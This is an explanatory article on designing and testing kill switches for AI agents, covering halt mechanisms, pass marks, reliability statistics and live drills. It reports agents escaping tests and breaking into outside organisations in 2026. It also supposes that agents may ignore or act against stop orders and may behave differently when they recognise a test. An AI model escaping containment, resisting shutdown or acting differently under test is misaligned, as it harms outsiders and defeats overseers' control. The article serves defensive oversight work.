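# Testing kill switches for AI agents under realistic conditions, and why independent testers should check them

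## What a kill switch for an AI agent is

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that runs in a loop with software tools so it can act as well as answer. It may search a company's records, run code, send an email or pay an invoice. A kill switch for an AI agent is the combination of alarm, decision and technical means that people use to halt the agent and whatever it has set in motion. The name comes from machinery, where a red button stops the machine, but an agent has no such button. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced after OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to the article, the bill would in practice mean a company disabling or throttling a number of technical processes.

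### Why stopping an agent differs from closing a program

An agent's model only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, passes it messages, runs the tool calls it writes, and can end its session. The harness determines what the agent can do, so telling an agent to stop achieves little if its tools still work, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

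Stopping an AI agent usually involves more than closing one program. The agent holds credentials, which are secret keys or tokens that prove its identity to other services, and any program that presents a stolen or leftover token can use it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber security agencies, describes how some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, adds work the agent has scheduled for later, programs it has launched that run independently, and saved instructions or altered settings that keep affecting other agents after the original run has ended. Stopping the agent can even trigger a new task, if another program is set to start one when the agent's regular signal fails to arrive.

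Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes a simple case in which an agent sends a payment instruction to another system and someone then stops the agent. The instruction may well remain in effect, and the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Effects that continue after the stop are called residual activity, and much of the work of testing a kill switch is looking for them.

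Powerful AI systems run across multiple computers, so there is no single plug to pull, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal scholar's study of how societies have learned to halt dangerous machines, compares AI agents with escalators, chemical plants and railways. An escalator's hazard is visible, anyone may press the stop button, and stopping is generally safe. Operators shut down a chemical plant in sequence because an abrupt stop can cause the release they want to prevent. On a railway, halting one train affects the others. Stopping an agent can also affect other systems, and control is divided among models, cloud services and companies. Unlike a train, a sufficiently capable agent may also act against the attempt to stop it. Perez concludes that a kill switch is mostly a set of institutions that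 determine who may order a stop and on what evidence, with the technical device as one component. For testers, this means that a kill switch can fail even if its device works perfectly on the bench.

### Detect, decide, halt, confirm

A kill switch works in four steps. First, a person or monitoring software must detect that an agent is doing harm and identify which one. Second, a person must decide to stop it, or a rule that people wrote beforehand must trigger the stop. Third, the technical mechanism must halt the agent. Fourth, somebody must confirm that the work has stopped.

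Products that vendors call "kill switches" cover quite different parts of this chain. Okta, which makes software for managing digital identities, says an administrator must activate its kill switch for agents manually. Policy violations and odd behaviour do not set it off, so it covers only the halting step. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes an automatic feature that monitors for triggers repeatedly starting an agent on the same records, sends alerts, and can disable a trigger once it passes a threshold. This feature detects, decides and halts, but only for one fault, whose main cost is wasted usage fees.

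Security practitioners expect detection to cause the most trouble. The security company CrowdStrike launched a tool that ends an agent's process, blocks it from restarting and cuts its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the rival firm Mitiga objected that users still need to know when to use the tool. The objection is correct, although Parnes sells detection and has an interest in making it.

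If a software supplier has built an agent into a product that a customer runs, it may be unclear who should shut it down. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks whether the supplier or the customer's chief information officer should press the button. Saul (2026), who heads customer incident response at Amazon Web Services, advises teams to settle such questions in advance with a decision tree that records what they can isolate without breaking their own production systems, and what harm doing nothing would cause. Security teams already handle incidents in four standard phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. In a workshop abstract published by the US standards institute NIST (2026), Saul argues that each phase needs rethinking when the target of an attack is an autonomous agent.

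Confirmation is the easiest step to leave out, because a quiet dashboard looks like success. Lu proposes an independent verifier that checks for running processes, pending tasks and access that still works. Neither the agent nor the software that carried out the shutdown can alter the verifier's criteria or records. The check is feasible even for very capable agents, because a verifier can see whether a process is still running without understanding the agent's task. In an emergency, the check comes after the halt and must not delay it. Lu notes that a successful check confirms only the conditions it covered.

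### Where a halt can act

A halt can take hold at five places, starting with the model and moving outward.

A stop request is a message asking the agent to halt, and it works only if the agent complies. An enforced stop is one that people impose from outside the agent, whether or not it complies. TechTarget's guide for businesses recommends keeping the kill switch entirely outside the agent's reasoning, on the ground that an agent able to ignore a stop command will ignore it. The guide presents this as a matter of logic and cites no experiment. But the design is justified even if an agent only might ignore the command, because nobody can then rely on compliance alone.

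The harness can stop an agent by refusing further tool calls or ending the session. This is quick and precise because the harness already sits between the model and everything the agent acts on. It does not by itself stop a program that the agent has launched elsewhere. TechTarget's guide recommends putting the switch outside the harness, in a separate control system.

**Credentials.** Revoking an agent's keys and tokens makes the services it uses refuse it wherever it is running, but the effect depends on the details of the system. In Okta, administrators must disable three things to stop an agent from obtaining new tokens: the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. Blocking new tokens does not necessarily cancel existing ones. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation for another such product, describes a permanent revocation labelled "kill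 switch" that leaves the agent's existing tokens valid until they expire. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers could exploit systems that check permissions only at start-up and then act on the stored answer. A stored permission could also remain in effect after a revocation.

Sub-agents complicate this further. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking a credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it through delegation, including those held by sub-agents. Under that scheme, an agent can keep running after the order, and a service will reject it only once the revocation reaches the service or the credential expires.

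Operators can cut an agent's network connections. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to stop agents' processes, restrict network access, and break the links between agents and the machines running their models. An agent that can't reach its model can't plan its next step, but a script it has already started keeps running because it doesn't need the model.

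**Computing power.** The last resort is to end the processes or turn off the servers, which also stops whatever else runs there. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating licence", so withholding the licence would cut off a system's computing power. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them.

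None of the five undoes what an agent has already done. Lu points out that once an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information outside, a shutdown may not be able to reverse it.

### Graceful and immediate halts, and what a kill switch is not

A graceful halt lets work in progress finish or reach a safe point, while an immediate halt cuts it off. A graceful halt avoids half-completed transactions but gives a harmful agent more time, so the choice depends on which problem is worse for the agent in question. The industry has no standard terms for these halts. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, uses "soft stop" for letting current work finish and "hard stop" for ending traffic at once. Perez uses "hard stop" for revoking the agent's identity and authorisations, and "soft stop" for reducing its permissions or its access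 to tools. A test plan should therefore state what happens to unfinished work rather than rely on these terms.

People often use "kill switch" for three related safeguards. Containment limits a running agent to its permitted systems. Guardrails block particular actions or outputs but let the agent continue the rest of its work. Monitoring provides the detection step by recording and flagging what the agent does, but it doesn't halt the agent. Lu's account of how to test dangerous agents shows the difference between containing and halting. If an agent gets out of an inner test environment but remains inside an outer one, the evaluators may let it run to learn what it does next. The agent is then still contained, but nobody has halted it. The evaluators must use the kill switch if real systems or people outside could be harmed, if the agent exceeds the agreed limits of the test, or if they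 can no longer monitor it adequately.

### A switch on paper and a switch that works

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch illustrates scope, meaning how much a single halt takes down. According to MuleSoft, an operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an extreme case, a whole tenant, which is a customer's entire account. A narrower halt does less harm if it is a mistake. MuleSoft promises that a "Restore" command reverses a false stop, meaning a halt with no good cause, within seconds. This matters because operators who fear the consequences of a false stop will hesitate when a halt is justified.

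The company also claims that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it," but the announcement includes no test results to support this. In a later post, MuleSoft claims that quarantining an agent blocks it at every model proxy (the gateway through which an agent reaches its model) simultaneously. MuleSoft's instructions for administrators, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe more limited protection. The feature works only on gateways that the customer manages, and it blocks an agent only at proxies where an administrator has individually applied the kill-switch policy. The setting that identifies agents must be the same in the detection and kill-switch policies, or the system may flag one identity and block another. A person must also review each case before an agent is quarantined.

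These conditions are reasonable, but a busy administrator can get any of them wrong without noticing. Daily use exposes the faults in most software, but nobody uses a kill switch on an ordinary day, so a proxy without the policy or a token that still works after being revoked can go unnoticed for a year, until an emergency. The switch also needs all four steps to work. If each works 95% of the time, and they fail independently, all four work together with a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so the switch fails about 19% of the time. Until someone has tested the switch under conditions like those of a real emergency, its operator can only claim that it would work. MuleSoft itself advises customers to practise killing and restoring an agent that is not in live use. TechTarget's guide recommends regular drills on live agents as well, to measure the response time and check that the credentials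 no longer work.

Few organisations appear to have tested a plan for responding to an AI incident. For its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton questioned 950 senior business leaders in ten industries between 23 February and 18 March 2026. Nearly three in four of their organisations were piloting, scaling or running AI agents. Only 20 per cent of all the organisations had a tested plan. The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports that another 48 per cent had a written but untested plan, 29 per cent were still developing one, and 3 per cent had none. Manufacturers were the least likely to have a tested plan, at 7 per cent, though this is only about seven of 100 respondents (Grant Thornton, 2026).

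The survey asked about response plans for AI failures in general. A company can rehearse such a plan around a table without ever halting an agent, so the one-in-five figure does not measure how many companies have a tested kill switch. Grant Thornton also sells advice on the gap it reports. A second poll, by the professional association ISACA, asked more directly about stopping AI systems. In its *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), which drew on more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, governance, security and related fields, 56 per cent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, and another 32 per cent believed they could do it within an hour.

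## Setting the pass mark before the test

Nearly a third of the professionals in ISACA's poll believed they could halt an AI system within an hour. A tester can't check that belief without knowing when the hour starts, what must have stopped by the end of it, and how often the halt may fail. The tester needs these criteria in writing before the first trial, because anyone who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one that the switch happens to meet.

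Chemical plants offer a model. Many have an emergency shutdown system, separate from the ordinary controls, that closes valves or cuts power when a reading passes a limit. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industries, requires a written specification before anyone designs such a system (IEC, 2003). The specification must define the plant's safe state, how fast the system must reach it, what counts as successful operation, how to reset the system afterwards, how often to test it and how many false shutdowns to accept. The IEC published a revised edition in 2016.

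Most of this also applies to agents. A kill switch needs pass marks for stopping time, completeness, scope, the state it leaves behind, and false stops.

### Stopping time

Stopping time runs from the first harmful action to the agent's last effect. Suppose a company has 200 agents that pay refunds. A faulty update makes each agent pay $40 a minute to customers who are not owed a refund, or $8,000 a minute in total. Monitoring raises the alarm after 4 minutes. Staff take 30 minutes to decide on a halt. The halt takes 1 minute and stops 180 of the agents. The other 20 run on servers the command does not reach, and the payment service accepts their credentials for another 15 minutes.

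The whole fleet runs for 35 minutes and pays out 35 × $8,000 = $280,000. The 20 remaining agents add 20 × $40 × 15 = $12,000 over the next 15 minutes, so the company loses $292,000 and the stopping time is 50 minutes. If the staff decide in 5 minutes, the loss falls to 10 × $8,000 + $12,000 = $92,000. An instant halt would save only $8,000, although the halt is what vendors advertise.

The company can use the same calculation to set a pass mark by working backwards from a loss it can bear, say $100,000. The 20 stragglers account for $12,000 of that, and the full fleet pays out the remaining $88,000 in 11 minutes. Detection and the halt take 5 of those minutes, which leaves 6 for the decision. The company can now write down two limits. The main fleet must halt within 11 minutes, and wrongful refunds must end within 26. If the staff take 7 minutes to decide, the drill fails, whatever their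 reasons.

The 15-minute tail is realistic. When an administrator revokes a user's access, Microsoft aims to notify participating services immediately, but warns that the notice may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Other services keep accepting an access token until it expires, by default after an hour. A one-hour tail would raise the stragglers' share of the loss from $12,000 to $48,000. Microsoft's figures are for user accounts, so a company should measure the delay for its own agents' credentials.

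The pass mark should apply to the slowest run as well as the median, because an agent can do damage during one slow run even if the median time is short. *Airlock* (2026) describes software that isolates the affected agents in a group and lets the others continue. In three sets of measurements, the median time from an alert to the software's first decision was between 0.40 and 0.45 seconds, but the slowest decision in one set took 14.59 seconds.

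### Completeness and scope

A status message is weak evidence that an agent has stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes three trials in which its authors interrupted a 30-second command in their own harness. Each time, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took effect, and the program then closed with the code that normally signals success. A tester who relied on the status message would have passed the stop in all three trials.

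*Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the pause and cancel functions in software kits for building agents, gives a testable definition of a complete stop. Once whoever ordered the stop sees that it has taken hold, no further effect of the run may land. An effect lands when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when a mail system accepts an email for delivery or a payment service captures a payment. The cancel functions in the study often failed to meet this definition. Tools running in a separate thread kept going after the cancel wherever the researchers could test this.

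*Airlock* lists similar gaps. In the version of OpenAI's Agents SDK that it covers, cancelling a run does not stop tools that the program must wait for. CrewAI, another kit for building agents, has no cancel function, only limits on time and the number of steps. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancel message may ignore it. The requirement "the operator can cancel the run" is therefore too weak, because each of these could meet it or come close while refunds continued.

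For the refund fleet, testers should count captured payments in the payment service's own ledger. A refund captured before the halt may reach the customer's bank two days later. Its arrival is not a new effect under the definition in *Stop Means Stop*, but the company still has to decide whether to reclaim the money.

Testers also have to decide how long to watch, and the period should outlast the longest-lived credential and the latest job an agent has scheduled. Some of Microsoft's access tokens last up to 28 hours, so ten minutes without activity could mean only that nothing has used a surviving token yet. Homeland Security News Wire describes a "stand-down drill" that deals with part of this problem. The agent passes only if it is doing nothing and can no longer access any system, so an idle agent with a working password fails. The article also says the drill must take place while agents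 are working as a team.

The result can also depend on what an agent is doing when the stop order arrives. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends stopping it before it contacts the model, midway through the model's answer, while it waits for a person's approval, during a tool call, and in the pause before a retry. The test plan should name these moments. Otherwise, testers may stop only idle agents, which is the easiest case.

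A halt can stop too little, as when the refund fleet's halt missed 20 agents, or too much. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez writes that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and restored access in stages until 1 July. Lu expects the same problem inside test systems, where incomplete records of who started which task make it hard to stop only the affected work. If the refund company also runs 50 agents that answer questions about deliveries, its pass mark should require all 200 refund agents to stop and all 50 delivery agents to keep working.

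### The state afterwards, and false stops

In a chemical plant, IEC requires the shutdown system to hold the process in its safe state until somebody resets it. The specification must also list conditions that are safe one at a time but dangerous together, such as several relief valves venting into the same flare. Similarly, one halted agent in the refund fleet can safely hand its unfinished refunds to a clerk, but 200 agents doing so at once could overwhelm the refunds department.

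Restarting the agents can cause new damage. *Stop Means Stop* requires that each intended effect happen at most once after a run resumes. According to *Airlock*, CrewAI's replay function runs every later task again, which could make the refund fleet pay the same customers twice. The company therefore needs a record of whether each unfinished refund was paid, and a named person who is authorized to restart the agents.

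Recovery time matters most when the stop was a mistake. Microsoft says that after an administrator re-enables a disabled account, the typical delay is 15 minutes for Teams and SharePoint and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange Online. MuleSoft promises to restore an agent within seconds, but it can keep that promise only for the parts it controls.

A switch can avoid every false stop by never firing, so the company has to say how many false stops it will accept in return for speed. Suppose a false stop costs it $4,000 and a real runaway happens once every two years. Cutting the decision time from 30 minutes to 5 saves $200,000 per runaway, or $100,000 a year on average. On money alone, the faster rule is worth having if it causes fewer than 25 extra false stops a year.

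That sum leaves out how people react to repeated false stops. The security company Check Point warns that users find ways round safeguards that interrupt work too readily, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, a Finnish article whose title means "An AI agent's kill switch is only the last resort". Check Point has an interest in saying so, because it promotes a technique for steering agents back on course as the alternative. Still, a switch that staff bypass protects nobody, so the company setting the limit would be wise to put it well below 25. A false stop can also do direct harm. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure the riders.

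For the refund fleet, the pass marks might read as follows.

| Requirement | Pass mark | Example of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | Main fleet halts within 11 minutes of the first wrongful refund; last refund within 26 | Staff decide after 7 minutes |
| Completeness | The ledger shows no later refund in the next 30 hours, and every credential is dead | All agents are idle, but one token still works |
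| Scope | All 200 refund agents stop and all 50 delivery agents continue | The halt misses 20 refund agents |
| Safe state | Each unfinished refund has a record as paid or unpaid; nothing restarts without the named manager | A scheduler restarts an agent overnight |
| False stops | No more than 6 a year | A seventh halt without good cause |

### Multiplying the steps

These limits define when the switch has worked, but the company also needs to say how often it may fail. Suppose separate tests show that monitoring catches 90% of runaways in time, staff decide in time in 95% of exercises, and the halt command works in 99% of trials. If the steps fail independently, the whole chain fails in about 15% of emergencies (1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99).

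Raising detection to 99% would lift the overall figure from 0.846 to 0.93, while a perfect halt command would lift it only to 0.855. The halt command tends to get most of the testing because engineers can test it easily and as often as they like, even though it has the least room for improvement.

Steps are independent if a failure in one doesn't change the chance of failure in the others. In a plain chain of steps, dropping this assumption changes the result only modestly. With the same three figures, the result must lie between 0.84, if the failures never coincide, and 0.90, if they overlap as much as possible. Measuring each step on a quiet day causes a larger error. In its standard for chemical plants, IEC warns that the fault that creates an emergency may also disable the equipment meant to respond to it, for instance when the ordinary controls and the shutdown system use similar parts.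 An agent fleet could have this weakness if a broken sign-in service both confused the agents and locked staff out of the halt console. If one emergency in ten began that way, the switch's reliability would fall from 0.85 to 0.76, and tests on quiet days would not reveal the drop.

Shared causes of failure weaken backups even more. If two ways of halting the fleet each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from the same sign-in service, both fail together about once in 900 attempts. The second switch then makes a complete failure only about 9 times rarer, instead of 100 times.

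IEC requires designers to consider whether layers of protection are independent, different in kind and physically separate. It also normally requires a manual control, such as a push button, that bypasses the shutdown system's own logic. Agent testers can apply the same thinking by listing everything that each step needs, including the sign-in service, the network, the cloud region and the staff chat system. Anything that appears more than once should be disabled in a drill.

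### What a clean record proves

If a company reports that its switch worked in all ten drills, that is only weak evidence that the switch is reliable. When the chance of success in each trial is R, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. A switch that fails a quarter of the time would therefore still pass every drill in about one in 18 sets of ten drills.

The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means running enough trials that a switch at the limit would have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all. If R is the required success rate, C is the confidence and n is the number of trials, setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), which Quality Digest calls the success run theorem. Supporting a failure rate under 5% (R = 0.95) takes 59 trials without a failure, and supporting one under 1% takes 299. As an approximation, n trials without a failure support a failure rate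 under 3/n.

IEC grades safety systems by their average probability of failure on demand, the chance that they fail when needed in an emergency. IEC 61511 uses the same four bands as IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The last column below gives the formula's result for the upper limit of each band.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the system cuts risk | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
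|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 29,956 |

The refund company's switch fails 15% of the time, which is too often for even the lowest band. IEC also does not credit a plant's ordinary control system with cutting risk by a factor of 10 or more unless its builders followed the safety standard. A stop button inside the harness is similar, because the harness is the agent's ordinary control system and few companies will have built it to a safety standard.

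The figure of 59 trials holds only if the trials are representative of real emergencies and independent of one another. Halting an idle agent 59 times in the morning is weak evidence that the switch will stop a busy fleet at night. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on applying these statistics to software, insists on independence. A program that receives identical input in identical conditions will often give an identical result, so 59 repeats of one script may amount to little more than a single trial. The chapter also warns that a hardware fault can hide a software fault in the same trial, so testers who discard a failed trial because "the network was down" may be throwing away evidence they need.

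A plan that allows one failure needs 93 trials to support the same 5% limit, and the company must choose that plan before the trials begin. If the company repairs the switch after a failure, it must restart the count from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different switch.

The company can run 299 automated trials of the halt command in a day, but at one drill with real staff a month, it would need almost five years to complete 59. Twelve clean monthly drills support only the claim that the whole chain fails less than 22% of the time. The company would do better to say openly that its evidence for the human steps is thin than to treat hundreds of automated halts as evidence for them.

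### How often to test

A kill switch can break after it passes a test, for instance when a halt credential expires. Safety engineers have a simple rule for how much protection a given test schedule provides.

Suppose hidden faults arrive at a constant rate of λ (lambda) a year, and a full test every T years finds and repairs them all. At time t after a test, the chance that the switch is broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, so its average is about λT/2. That average is the probability of failure on demand for an emergency that comes at a random moment. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that it is also the average share of the time between tests that the system is down.

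If a switch develops one hidden fault every five years, λ = 0.2. Annual tests then give 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.10, and monthly tests give 0.2 × (1/12) / 2 = 0.008. More frequent testing alone moves the switch from the edge of the lowest band into the second.

The gain depends on the tests reaching every fault. Suppose the monthly test fires the halt command but never checks sub-agents or outside services, so it can find only 70% of possible faults. The other 30% can be found only by a full test every three years. Control Global's *SIS* gives the formula for this case, which adds the results for the two groups. The faults covered by the monthly test contribute 0.7 × 0.2 × (1/12) / 2 = 0.006, and the rest contribute 0.3 × 0.2 × 3 / 2 = 0.09. The total is about 0.10, no better than with a full test once a year.

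Testing the easy 70% every hour would still leave the 0.09. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, shows the same limit with an imaginary valve. A full test every four years gives the valve a failure probability of 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months lowers that to 0.015, but no amount of partial testing can lower it below 0.014.

Some parts go untested for understandable reasons. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* mentions components that a test would destroy, components that engineers cannot test while the plant is running, and tests that would endanger workers. Companies with live agents constantly face the second problem, because a full test of the switch interrupts the business. The pass mark should therefore list the parts that the routine test leaves out and give a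 date for testing each one.

HSE limits the λT/2 formula to systems that face no more than one emergency a year and no more than two per test interval. It also advises keeping the emergency rate multiplied by the test interval well below 1, so that tests find faults before an emergency occurs. With one runaway every two years, annual tests give a product of 0.5, which is too high, and monthly tests give 0.04. Systems that people use often may need a different measure. NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute, note that the IEC standards recommend counting failures per hour when a safety function works continuously. A company that halts agents every day can also learn more from its records of those halts than from the formula.

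Testing can also leave equipment worse than before. Staff may reconnect parts incorrectly or test the wrong component, and the test itself can introduce defects, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. If one drill in 200 leaves the refund company's switch disarmed until the next drill, that adds 0.005 to the monthly figure of 0.008. Each test should end with a check that the switch is armed again.

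### Software that changes every week

The formula was made for valves and relays, which wear out, whereas software fails in other ways. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* separates two kinds of failure. In the first, a program may have crashed or frozen before the emergency, and it stays broken until somebody notices. An expired credential behaves the same way, and λT/2 describes both reasonably well. In the second, the program is running but contains a design error that only some emergencies trigger. The chance of failure is then the same at every emergency, however recently anyone tested the switch, and the chapter shows that such faults add nothing to the average that the formula calculates. A kill switch could therefore score 0.008 on the formula and still fail in one emergency out of ten because of a timing error. Only varied trials, in the numbers that the success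 run theorem gives, can put a limit on that risk.

Frequent updates also undermine the assumption that faults arrive at a steady rate, because the faults they cause arrive on release days. If a company releases new software every week and each release has a 1% chance of breaking the switch, the chance that at least one release in a year breaks it is 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41%. An automatic test before each release goes live would catch many of these faults right away, while a monthly test could leave a broken switch in service for weeks. Updates also make a clean record weaker evidence, since 59 trials spread over a year of weekly releases are trials of about 52 different systems.

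For chemical plants, IEC requires a full test after any change to the shutdown system's logic, unless a review and a partial test show that the change was made correctly. Changes elsewhere in the plant also need a review, because they may alter how often emergencies happen or what kind they are. For a fleet of agents, a new model is a change of this second kind. It may make the agents faster or more likely to delegate work to sub-agents, even if the kill switch's code stays the same.

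A full retest makes sense after a change to the model, the harness or the way agents obtain credentials, or after agents gain a new tool, permission or way to start other agents. If the alarm thresholds change, the company should retest detection, and a new on-call team should practice deciding whether to stop an agent. Changes that look like routine administration can also require a retest. For example, when a company moves to software that supports Microsoft's faster revocation system, access tokens can last up to 28 hours instead of one. That is harmless if every service receives the revocation notice, but a service that misses it may accept the token for more than a day, so the company needs to repeat the completeness test.

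## Making the test realistic without causing harm

The refund company's 59 trials count as evidence only if they resemble a real emergency. But a realistic test is also dangerous, because it involves working agents with real permissions and a planted fault. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of several organisations outside the tests.

### What makes a test realistic

Test agents need the same permissions they would have in production and the workload of a busy day. They often have fewer permissions, so testers have fewer credentials to revoke and fewer places to check for work that is still running. A command that halts five agents in a second may also take much longer when 200 are busy, for instance if the sign-in service limits how many revocations it accepts per minute.

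The agents should also be partway through their tasks when the order to stop comes, with sub-agents running and jobs scheduled for later. Testers may have to arrange this. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six agents for two weeks while 20 researchers tried to make them misbehave. The software woke each agent every 30 minutes by default and could also run jobs at set times. But the agents rarely scheduled jobs unless their owners told them to, and many scheduled jobs failed to run until the researchers upgraded the software during the study. A kill switch tested before that upgrade could have passed just because the broken scheduler ran no jobs after the halt. Testers should therefore watch each scheduled job run at least once before they trigger the switch, then keep watching for longer than the interval between wake-ups.

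The drill should test whoever is on call that day, without warning them. Staff who know a drill starts at ten o'clock will be at their desks with the halt console open, so the drill can't measure how long it takes to reach them.

Finally, the trigger should look like a realistic fault. For the refund fleet, it might be an update with an error in the refund rule, so that the monitoring has to pick out the incorrect refunds from thousands of ordinary payments. An alert labelled "test" does not test detection. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently.

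### Five kinds of test

Companies usually start with cheap tests and move towards the live system as each one passes.

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle a runaway agent talk through how they would respond. They may discover that two managers each expect the other to authorise the halt, or that nobody has the payment provider's emergency number. But the exercise can't reveal a broken halt command, because everyone assumes the command works.

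A component test checks one part of the switch by itself. For example, an engineer might revoke a test agent's credential and then try to use it. Component tests are the best way to catch a part that an update has broken, because a script can repeat them hundreds of times and run them before every release. They miss faults between parts, such as an alarm that identifies an agent by one name when the halt command needs another.

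A staging copy reproduces the live system on separate machines. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea each built one to study how agents leak data. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues describe how the institutes connected agents to local imitations of file stores, databases and code repositories, and adjusted the timestamps to fit each scenario. The institutes left in irrelevant files and old records, like those a real company would have. They could not imitate the messaging service Slack well enough, so they used a real workspace, where actual users could see anything an agent posted.

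The refund company can plant a harmful fault in a staging copy and trigger the whole chain without risking a customer's money. But the copy includes only the connections its builders know about, and it becomes less accurate each time the live system changes.

The next test uses a small share of live traffic, say two of the 200 refund agents. It shows how long the real payment service keeps accepting a revoked credential, and whether the live servers have the same settings as the copy. It provides little evidence about halting all 200 agents at once.

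An unannounced live drill halts the whole fleet. It is the only one of the five methods that tests detection, decision, halt and confirmation together on the real system. But each drill covers only one kind of fault on one night, and a company can't hold many of them.

For the refund company, the costs and dangers might look like this. The last two rows assume that the planted fault reaches real customers and that a second stop takes 15 minutes to end the payments.

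| Test | Cost | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Two hours for eight people | Managers trust a plan that nobody has tried |
| Component test | A few days of engineering, then almost nothing per run | A mistyped command halts live agents |
| Staging copy | Building the copy and keeping it up to date | The copy has a connection to a live service that nobody knew about |
| Two live agents | Close supervision for an hour | 2 × $40 × 15 = $1,200 in wrongful refunds |
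| Unannounced live drill | All refunds wait until the restart, and on-call staff lose an evening | 200 × $40 × 15 = $120,000 in wrongful refunds |

### Breaking live systems on purpose

Large internet companies have deliberately broken their own live systems for years. Around 2010, Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when engineers are available to deal with the consequences. Netflix engineers developed this into a method called chaos engineering. They choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of videos that viewers start each second, and predict that it will stay steady during a particular fault. Then they cause the fault and check whether it does. A later Netflix system exposes a small share of users to the fault, compares them with an equal share of unexposed users, and ends the experiment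 automatically if the exposed group's service gets noticeably worse.

The method needs one change for kill switches. Netflix wants its whole service to keep running during the fault, whereas the refund company wants 200 agents to stop and everything else to keep running. The refund company's measure of normal service should therefore cover the 50 delivery agents and the rest of the business, and the test should end if that measure drops.

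Google has run a disaster-recovery testing programme since 2006. Its book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a test in which engineers looked for hidden dependencies by blocking access to one database out of a hundred. Within minutes, people inside and outside Google lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the test at once, but their attempt to undo the block failed because the undo procedure, which they had never tried in a test environment, was faulty. They restored access by another method within about an hour.

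A tabletop exercise would almost certainly have missed this, because nobody knew that the procedure for undoing the block did not work. The participants would have agreed that undoing the block was the right response and moved on. The same could happen with a kill switch if everyone agrees that the halt command is the right response and nobody sends it.

Live tests are easier to justify at Netflix than at a company whose agents move money. A viewer whose film stalls can press play again, but a company can't recall an email and can't always reverse a payment. But a company that avoids live tests leaves some parts of its switch untested for years, and, as the calculation for partial tests showed, no number of easier tests makes up for that. A reasonable compromise is to halt real agents during real work, but plant the fault where it can affect only accounts the company owns.

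### Tests that reached outsiders in 2026

The serious accidents of 2026 happened in tests of how well AI models can hack, not in kill-switch drills. But a realistic drill has much in common with those tests, including capable agents, working permissions and the chance that a setup mistake will expose outsiders.

Several of the accidents involved Irregular, a security company that builds imitation company networks where AI developers can test their models. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during its tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive later said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests. In one scenario, the fictional target had the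 same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company normally checks such names, but this site was little known and the check missed it.

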